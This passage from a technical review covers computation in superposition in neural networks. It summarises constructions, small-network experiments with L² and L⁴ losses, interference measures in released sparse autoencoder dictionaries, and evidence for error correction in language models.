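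Whoever reads the layer selects a particular AND by supplying its readout vector. A readout matrix for all the ANDs has one row for each pair and contains far more numbers than the layer itself. When the next layer has to use specified ANDs, the information that selects them must fit into that layer's own weights, and the lower bound applies.

The second and third rows both describe constructions, so d^1.5 is what one method achieves, not a limit. Much of the difference between the rows comes from how many neurons each feature uses. A feature writes to √(d/s) neurons in the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues, but to only about log m in the codes of Adler and Shavit. When each feature uses fewer neurons, each neuron collects reading errors from fewer features, so the layer can handle more features. But each shared neuron also causes a larger error. For a million features, log m is about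 14, so one shared neuron shifts a reading by about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the 50 neurons per feature in the earlier example. The thresholds remove errors of either size.

These results show what a designer can build. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that both constructions are sparse and that their error bounds are asymptotic, so they leave open whether a trained network of ordinary size computes in this way. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, in which slight changes to the activations barely changed the output, as weak evidence for error correction in a trained model.

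### Readable features that the network does not use

A layer with random weights has learned nothing, yet every pairwise AND is readable from it. The same is true of XOR, which is active when exactly one of two features is, because

f₁ XOR f₂ = f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂)

The original features can also be read after the random layer, so a weighted sum of three readout vectors gives the XOR. If each of the three readings is within ε of its true value, the XOR reading is within 4ε.

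Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's 2024 observation that linear probes can detect XORs of arbitrary concepts in language models. A probe could detect whether exactly one of two unrelated statements is true even if the model had no use for that information, because nonlinear layers make such combinations readable as a by-product. They conclude that successful probing is not strong evidence that a model uses a concept, even if the probe's direction explains 80% of the variance. They add that some features found by sparse autoencoders may also play no part in the model's later computation.

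This must be very common, given the number of weights. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 100 million weights leading to a next layer of the same width. If all 500 billion pairwise ANDs of a million features are readable from it, there is one weight for every 5,000 ANDs, so the next layer can't have a separately chosen use for more than a tiny fraction of them.

It can be hard to tell whether a network uses a readable feature. Suppose that three neurons hold f₁, f₂ and their AND, and that later layers use only f₁. A probe with the weights 1, 1 and −2 reads the XOR perfectly. If a researcher removes the component of the activation vector along the probe's weights, the first neuron's value also changes, which may change the network's output. This could look like evidence that the network uses the XOR, although it uses only f₁. In this example, the researcher can rule that out by checking the next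 layer's weights, which are zero for the second and third neurons.

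## What trained networks and released dictionaries show

The constructions of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit show that a designer can make a layer compute more features than it has neurons, but training might produce something different. Researchers have looked for computation in superposition in networks with as few as 50 neurons, where they can inspect every weight. They have also tested indirect predictions in language models, whose features nobody knows in advance. These studies use different criteria, so their results can differ without contradicting one another.

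### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues gave a small network a task that seems to need twice as many neurons as it has. The input is a list x of 100 numbers. Each number is nonzero with small probability p, in which case it takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network has to output the ReLU of every number, using a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons.

One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so a simple solution gets 50 outputs right and returns 0 for the other 50. Each of those other 50 outputs has a mean-square error of p/6, so the average over all 100 outputs is p/12. On sparse inputs, the trained network had an error below p/12, as if it computed more than 50 functions.

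Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The original network first embeds the 100 numbers as nearly perpendicular unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carries the embedded input past the neurons to the output, where each number's own embedding vector serves as its readout. If M is the interference matrix of the embedding, this route delivers Mx. The training target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to supply the difference:

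ReLU(x) + (I − M)x

The second term mixes a little of every other input into each output. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical share is about 3%.

To test whether this term mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on the combined target and varied the mixing. Without mixing, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without mixing. With random mixing matrices, the error fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose.

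The rank argument behind the interference floor may explain why mixing helps. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part changes sign with x, and the corresponding part of the network's output is a linear map of rank at most 50, because the network has only 50 neurons and no added constants. Without mixing, the x/2 part of the target is equally large in all 100 directions, so a map of rank 50 leaves a mean-square error of at least p/24 per output, half that of the simple solution. With mixing, the target is larger in some directions than in others, so the network can leave out the 50 that add the least error when omitted. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained neurons concentrated on about 50 directions, mostly those in which the mixing term is positive.

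They could not fully explain the network. Weights they built from the mixing matrix alone beat the simple solution but not the trained network, which is one reason their title includes "probably". Their result concerns the average squared error on graded values, so another training objective might still produce computation in superposition.

### A loss that penalises large errors

Heimersheim, who co-wrote that critique, then helped find such an objective. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x), and replaced the average squared error (L² loss) with the average fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss).

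A fourth-power loss penalizes neglecting a feature more heavily than a squared loss does. One error of 0.5 and 25 errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, 0.25. With fourth powers, the totals are 0.0625 and 0.0025, so the single large error adds 25 times as much to the loss as the 25 small ones combined. Higher powers give the largest error even more weight, which brings the loss closer to a uniform error bound. But the loss is still an average over random inputs, so a low value doesn't guarantee a small error on every input.

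The network still learned half the features and ignored the rest under L² loss, but it handled all 100 about equally well under L⁴ loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured each feature's mean-square error on inputs where its value was positive. The standard deviation of these errors across features was 3% of the mean under L⁴ loss and 100% under L². Every power above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave similarly even errors. The simple solution's L⁴ loss was about 28 times that of the trained network.

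However, the L⁴ network does worse on the original measure, mean-square error. When Borobia and colleagues trained networks on this task with p = 0.01, the error was 0.00119 under L⁴ loss and 0.00083 under L² loss. The L² figure is p/12, the error of the simple solution. The L⁴ network avoids complete failure on half the features but makes small errors on many outputs, including those of absent features. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the next layer needs a low average error or a usable reading of every feature.

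In the L⁴ network, each feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, on five to seven of the 50 neurons, and slightly negative weights on the others. Each neuron has large positive weights for 10 to 12 features. The output weights are almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. To check whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activation values produced by one feature on the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output.

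The network's gain is about 0.81, so it underestimates active features. A gain below 1 also reduces interference in the outputs of absent features, which far outnumber the active ones.

Once each feature's neurons are chosen, three numbers describe most of the solution: a weight for the feature's own neurons, a weight for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. A network built this way had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Hand-designed assignments had 1.12 times the loss if the features shared few neurons. A random assignment without this adjustment had 1.90 times the loss.

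These assignments resemble the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues, although those were designed for Boolean ANDs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also cite concurrent work by Gibson, whose network learned binary codes too, but only has to mark which inputs are active, whatever their strength. In a larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether the mechanism was the same. Shi and colleagues accept the proposed mechanism for the tested model, but they do not conclude from it that representing features and computing with them generally have different training requirements.

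### The worst case in 400 networks

Being able to detect a feature on every input is a stricter criterion than an even spread of average errors, and Borobia and colleagues tested it in 400 small networks. They treated the input weights as the feature matrix Φ and assumed Boolean values. For each feature, they computed κ, the number of active features at which worst-case linear detection fails. The test describes what the learned vectors permit before the ReLU, not how the network performs on the graded inputs used in training.

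The main comparison has twice as many features as neurons. It uses 20 networks for each combination of loss and width (10 at width 400), along with untrained random matrices. In the table, interference is the code factor described earlier, which is the smallest squared interference possible with the vectors, divided by the rank-trace floor. The κ columns give the lowest κ among each network's features.

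| Width | Interference, L² | Interference, L⁴ | Interference, untrained | Lowest κ, L² | Lowest κ, L⁴ | Lowest κ, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

Under L² loss, the weakest feature is detectable only when at most one feature is active, and at width 50 it is undetectable even then. Borobia and colleagues attribute this to unequal vector lengths. A neglected feature has a very short vector, so activating it barely changes the activation vector, and a small combination of other features has the same effect. Its leverage is also tiny, because leverage grows with the square of a vector's length. In an earlier set of L² networks, the thresholded output correctly identified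 a single active feature in only 49% of trials, consistent with half the features being neglected.

After training with L⁴ loss, every feature is detectable when up to four features are active at width 50 and up to ten at width 400, compared with three and eight for the untrained matrices. The leverage bound described earlier limits the lowest κ to about 10.9 at width 50 and 29.3 at width 400 for any choice of feature vectors.

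Doubling the number of features reduced the lowest κ under L⁴ loss from 6.02 to 4.31 at width 100 and from 8.04 to 5.62 at width 200. Doubling the probability that a feature is active during training left the lowest κ almost unchanged at width 50 and reduced it slightly at width 200.

### A shrinking advantage

Before training the widest networks, Borobia and colleagues used the three smaller widths to predict a lowest κ of 10.79 at width 400. The measured value was 10.51, 2.6% lower. The close match supports regular growth over the tested range, but a two-parameter curve fitted to three points is weak evidence for a general law.

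The absolute advantage of training also stopped growing at the fourth width. The difference in κ between L⁴ and untrained matrices was 1.33, 1.59, 1.80 and 1.60 at the four widths. Their ratio fell at every step, from 1.42 to 1.18. Across all four widths, κ grew roughly as d^0.41 for the trained networks and as d^0.50 for the untrained matrices.

If both trends continued, untrained matrices would catch up at a width of about 3,000. Borobia and colleagues do not offer this as a prediction, because other curves fit equally well and can change that width by a factor of two. All the networks also had the same 50,000 training steps, so the widest had the least optimisation per parameter, and more training might restore their advantage.

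### What changes when only the readouts learn

In another experiment, Borobia and colleagues froze random feature vectors and trained only the output weights. At width 100, the lowest κ was 4.12, close to the 4.37 of completely untrained networks. Training both sets of weights raised it to 6.01. This comparison is mainly a check on the experiment, because κ depends only on the feature vectors, which could not improve while frozen.

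With frozen vectors, the learned readouts had 1.92 times the least possible squared interference at width 100. Their training loss was still 4.7 times lower than that of the pseudoinverse, which has the least interference, so the excess was not a failure of training. Minimising interference was not the best way to perform the task after the ReLU and with graded inputs.

When both sets of weights could change, low interference no longer conflicted with low loss. Interference was 1.02 times the minimum, and loss was 8.4 times lower than with the pseudoinverse. High interference in a readout therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned its task badly.

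### Readings that the authors withdrew

Borobia and colleagues tested the same networks on random inputs. They thresholded each network's outputs and measured how many features could be active with all decisions correct together on at least 95% of inputs. They then applied the same test to linear probes fitted to the activations after the ReLU. This criterion is threshold recovery of all features together on most inputs.

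The network and the probe were predicted to tie. Under L⁴ loss, they tied at width 50, but the network led by 0.35 active features on average at widths 100 and 200, and by 2.00 at width 400. Under L² loss, neither could reliably identify even one active feature. On untrained vectors, the probe led by 1.0 to 2.6 active features.

The probe could have used the network's own output weights, but the fitting procedure did not find them in any of the 80 L⁴ networks of width 100 or more. The network's lead over the probe under L⁴ loss therefore does not show that its output can do something a linear readout cannot.

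Borobia and colleagues also withdrew two claims after finding an error in how they chose the cut-off. Their search left out the default value of 1/2, which lowered the results for the widest networks by up to five active features. One of the claims was that two summaries of the success rates ranked the decoders differently. With the error fixed, the rankings match at every width.

The other was that a probe applied before the ReLU could handle a full active feature more than the network, which suggested that the ReLU discarded that much information. After correction, the probe's advantage is at most a quarter of a feature under L⁴ loss, and at width 400 the network leads by 0.6. On untrained vectors, the probe's advantage grows from 2.45 features at width 50 to 10.90 at width 400. A ReLU with a single cut-off therefore loses a lot of linearly readable information on random vectors, but very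 little on vectors trained to work with it.

A third withdrawn claim was that more active features during training improved κ. The original comparison included networks with different numbers of features per neuron.

### Forty matrices from language models

Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices from language models. According to their abstract, these were 24 decoders of sparse autoencoders and 16 output matrices from the neuron layers of LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolution and attention. Each column of a decoder is the vector that one dictionary feature adds to the reconstructed activation, and each column of an output matrix is the vector that one neuron writes. They assessed the matrices using the least possible squared interference and a worst-case bound on detection, both calculated from the matrix alone.

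All 40 matrices were further above the rank-trace floor than random matrices of the same shape. Their least squared interference was between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the floor, compared with at most 1.0005 times for the random matrices. Even the largest excess is modest for a typical reading, because 20% more squared interference raises the root-mean-square interference by only about 10%.

Released and random matrices differ more in the worst case. The leverage bound proves that each released matrix has at least one feature that is undetectable once enough features can be active at the same time. That threshold ranges from 13 to 45 active features across the released matrices, and it is 4 to 40 higher for random matrices of the same shape. The two results are not independent, because both come from how unevenly leverage is spread.

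Dictionaries often have more features active at once than these worst-case limits allow. One group of autoencoders for the model Pythia-160m keeps 64 features active at a time. For a random matrix with 4,096 features in the model's 768 dimensions, the leverage bound rules out worst-case detection once about 32 are active. One therefore can't rely on linear detection to work for every possible combination of features in such dictionaries, though the combinations where it fails may be rare.

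The layer affected the ratio of interference to its floor more than the dictionary size did. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 at layer 17 but 1.0178 at the last layer. For Pythia-160m, increasing the dictionary from 5.3 to 85.3 features per dimension raised the ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073. The middle layers did not have the highest ratio in every model family.

### A control with random weights

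Training an autoencoder might produce uneven leverage whatever its input. To separate this effect from the model's influence, Borobia and colleagues used two sets of dictionaries released by EleutherAI, a research organisation. One set came from the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other from a copy with random weights. Both sets used the same training method, data and layers.

The dictionary from the random copy was closer to the floor than the trained model's in all ten layers. Its ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 and hardly varied with depth. The trained model's smallest ratio was 1.0105, and its ratio at the last sampled layer was 1.0319. Fitting an autoencoder therefore accounts for little of the excess, and most of it depends on what the model has learned. This conclusion is based on a single pair of models.

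A trained model, unlike a random matrix, represents features, and it might use some directions more heavily because those features are related. The excess therefore need not be a defect in the model.

### What a decoder matrix leaves out

A decoder matrix does not show which features are active together, or how often. It may also contain the never-active vectors mentioned earlier, which change every other feature's leverage without affecting anything the autoencoder computes. Borobia and colleagues note that the widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain such vectors.

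The decoder also does not show how well the autoencoder reads features, because the autoencoder reads them with a separate encoder. Measuring the encoder's error also requires real activations, because the part of an activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct can also shift the readings.

A dictionary's columns may not be the model's own features, since a dictionary of a different size can split one feature into several or merge several into one. The vectors for the neuron layers do belong to the model, but a neuron can be active on many inputs and take part in several features. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether a higher ratio makes probing, steering or other practical uses of a dictionary less successful.

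### Predicting errors from angles

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the angles between two concepts' vectors predict that a language model will fail to combine them. It judged failure by whether the model's final answer was correct. It did not measure the error of any readout or test a threshold guarantee.

The interference score is calculated from the vectors for all the concepts in a task. Each vector has a value, which is the sum of its absolute cosines with the other vectors divided by the total number of vectors, and the score is the largest of these values. For two vectors, the score is half the absolute cosine between them.

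Lu and colleagues first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". They used between 4% and 80% of the possible commands for training, and the networks' activation vectors had 8 to 64 dimensions. They then ranked the test commands by interference and measured how well the ranking identified errors, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking scores about equal to the share of wrong answers, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

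The ranking beat a random one in all 11 settings with enough errors to analyse. Some improvements were large, such as from 0.30 to 0.46, and others were slight, such as from 0.53 to 0.57. The relationship generally held among commands of the same length. In 11 of 13 settings, the score was also more strongly related to failure than word frequency or co-occurrence was.

One test of how much depended on the individual network used 75 networks, kept from a larger set trained on the same data with different random seeds. Each network's errors were predicted with the rankings from all 75. When these rankings were ordered from worst to best predictor, the network's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. This difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the predictive information seems to be common to networks trained on the same data.

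### Two-step questions and facts in other languages

The tests on language models used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues kept only cases in which the model could name the author and, when asked separately, give that author's birth year. They took one activation vector from each single-step question and used these vectors to predict the answer to the combined question, without running the model on it.

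| Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The ranking helps to find difficult questions. However, the correlations between interference and correctness ranged from −0.15 to −0.21, so the score accounts for only about 2–4% of the variance in whether an answer is right.

The results also depend on centering the activations. Questions of the same type have similar activation vectors, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each group's average vector before measuring angles. Without this step, the ranking for Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.778, slightly worse than random, and higher interference was associated with more correct answers.

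For facts in other languages, they compared the activation for an English question with a set of directions typical of the target language. With Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting score beat a random ranking in all ten languages, by 0.42 to 0.22 for Dutch but only 0.77 to 0.71 for Korean. With Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, it beat random in 19 of 20 cases, 18 of them significantly. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly from Chinese text.

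These results need not conflict with the proof by Garg and colleagues that feature vectors can be nearly parallel without affecting linear readings. Their construction adds the same vector to every feature vector, and subtracting a group average can remove such a shared component. Lu and colleagues also argue that a real network's readouts are imperfect. If a readout differs from the ideal one by a vector of length η, its reading changes by at most η times the length of the activation vector. That length is larger when the active features point in similar directions.

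This explanation can account for only a limited effect with two features. The sum of two unit vectors has length 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they point in the same direction, so the bound rises by at most 41%. Opposite vectors have a shorter sum, although they also score as interfering. The activations of whole questions also contain many features, and similar questions may be hard to combine for other reasons. A stronger test would change the angles inside a model and measure whether the errors change.

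### Do later layers correct errors?

In the deep networks of Hänni and colleagues, errors accumulate unless some layers remove them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of such error removal in six language models from different developers, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly later layers respond to a change in an activation vector. This measure does not give the error in any feature's reading.

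One experiment rotated each activation from an early layer, usually layer 2, towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured the resulting change in the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but beyond some angle the effect rose sharply. A network that corrects small errors would behave like this, but so would one that is merely insensitive to small changes.

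The more specific test compares a change along one feature's direction with a change split between two. A network that corrects interference should respond to a real feature while suppressing a mixture of small disturbances. Suppose we scale two directions so that each one alone triggers a strong response at size 1. The study fits an exponent q such that a mixture with amounts u and v triggers the same response when

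u^q + v^q = 1

If q is 2, only the size of the change matters, so an equal mixture of two directions works as well as either direction alone, whereas if q is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. A model with q = 2 cannot respond more strongly to more than d directions, because its response depends on only d independent quantities. A model therefore needs q greater than 2 to respond differently to features in superposition than to all other directions.

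Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature directions with three kinds of control. Contrastive directions came from pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The other two kinds came from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a strong effect on later layers.

| Direction | Average exponent q | 95% confidence interval |
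|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |

The effect is small. With q = 2.42, an equal mixture has to be about 6% larger than a change along a single direction to produce the same response. But the result for contrastive directions held in all six models, at several layers and with other measures of the response. When the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to about 2.

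The correction measured in the language models may be weak partly because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a small network built to remove noise, where the true features are known, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. The language models could therefore have stronger correction along features that the candidate directions only approximate. The small network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so this comparison can't establish how strong the correction in the language models is.

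A high exponent alone does not identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also consider the possibility that normal activations lie on a curved surface and that later layers push small deviations back towards it. This would be error correction too, but it would not require a fixed direction for each feature.
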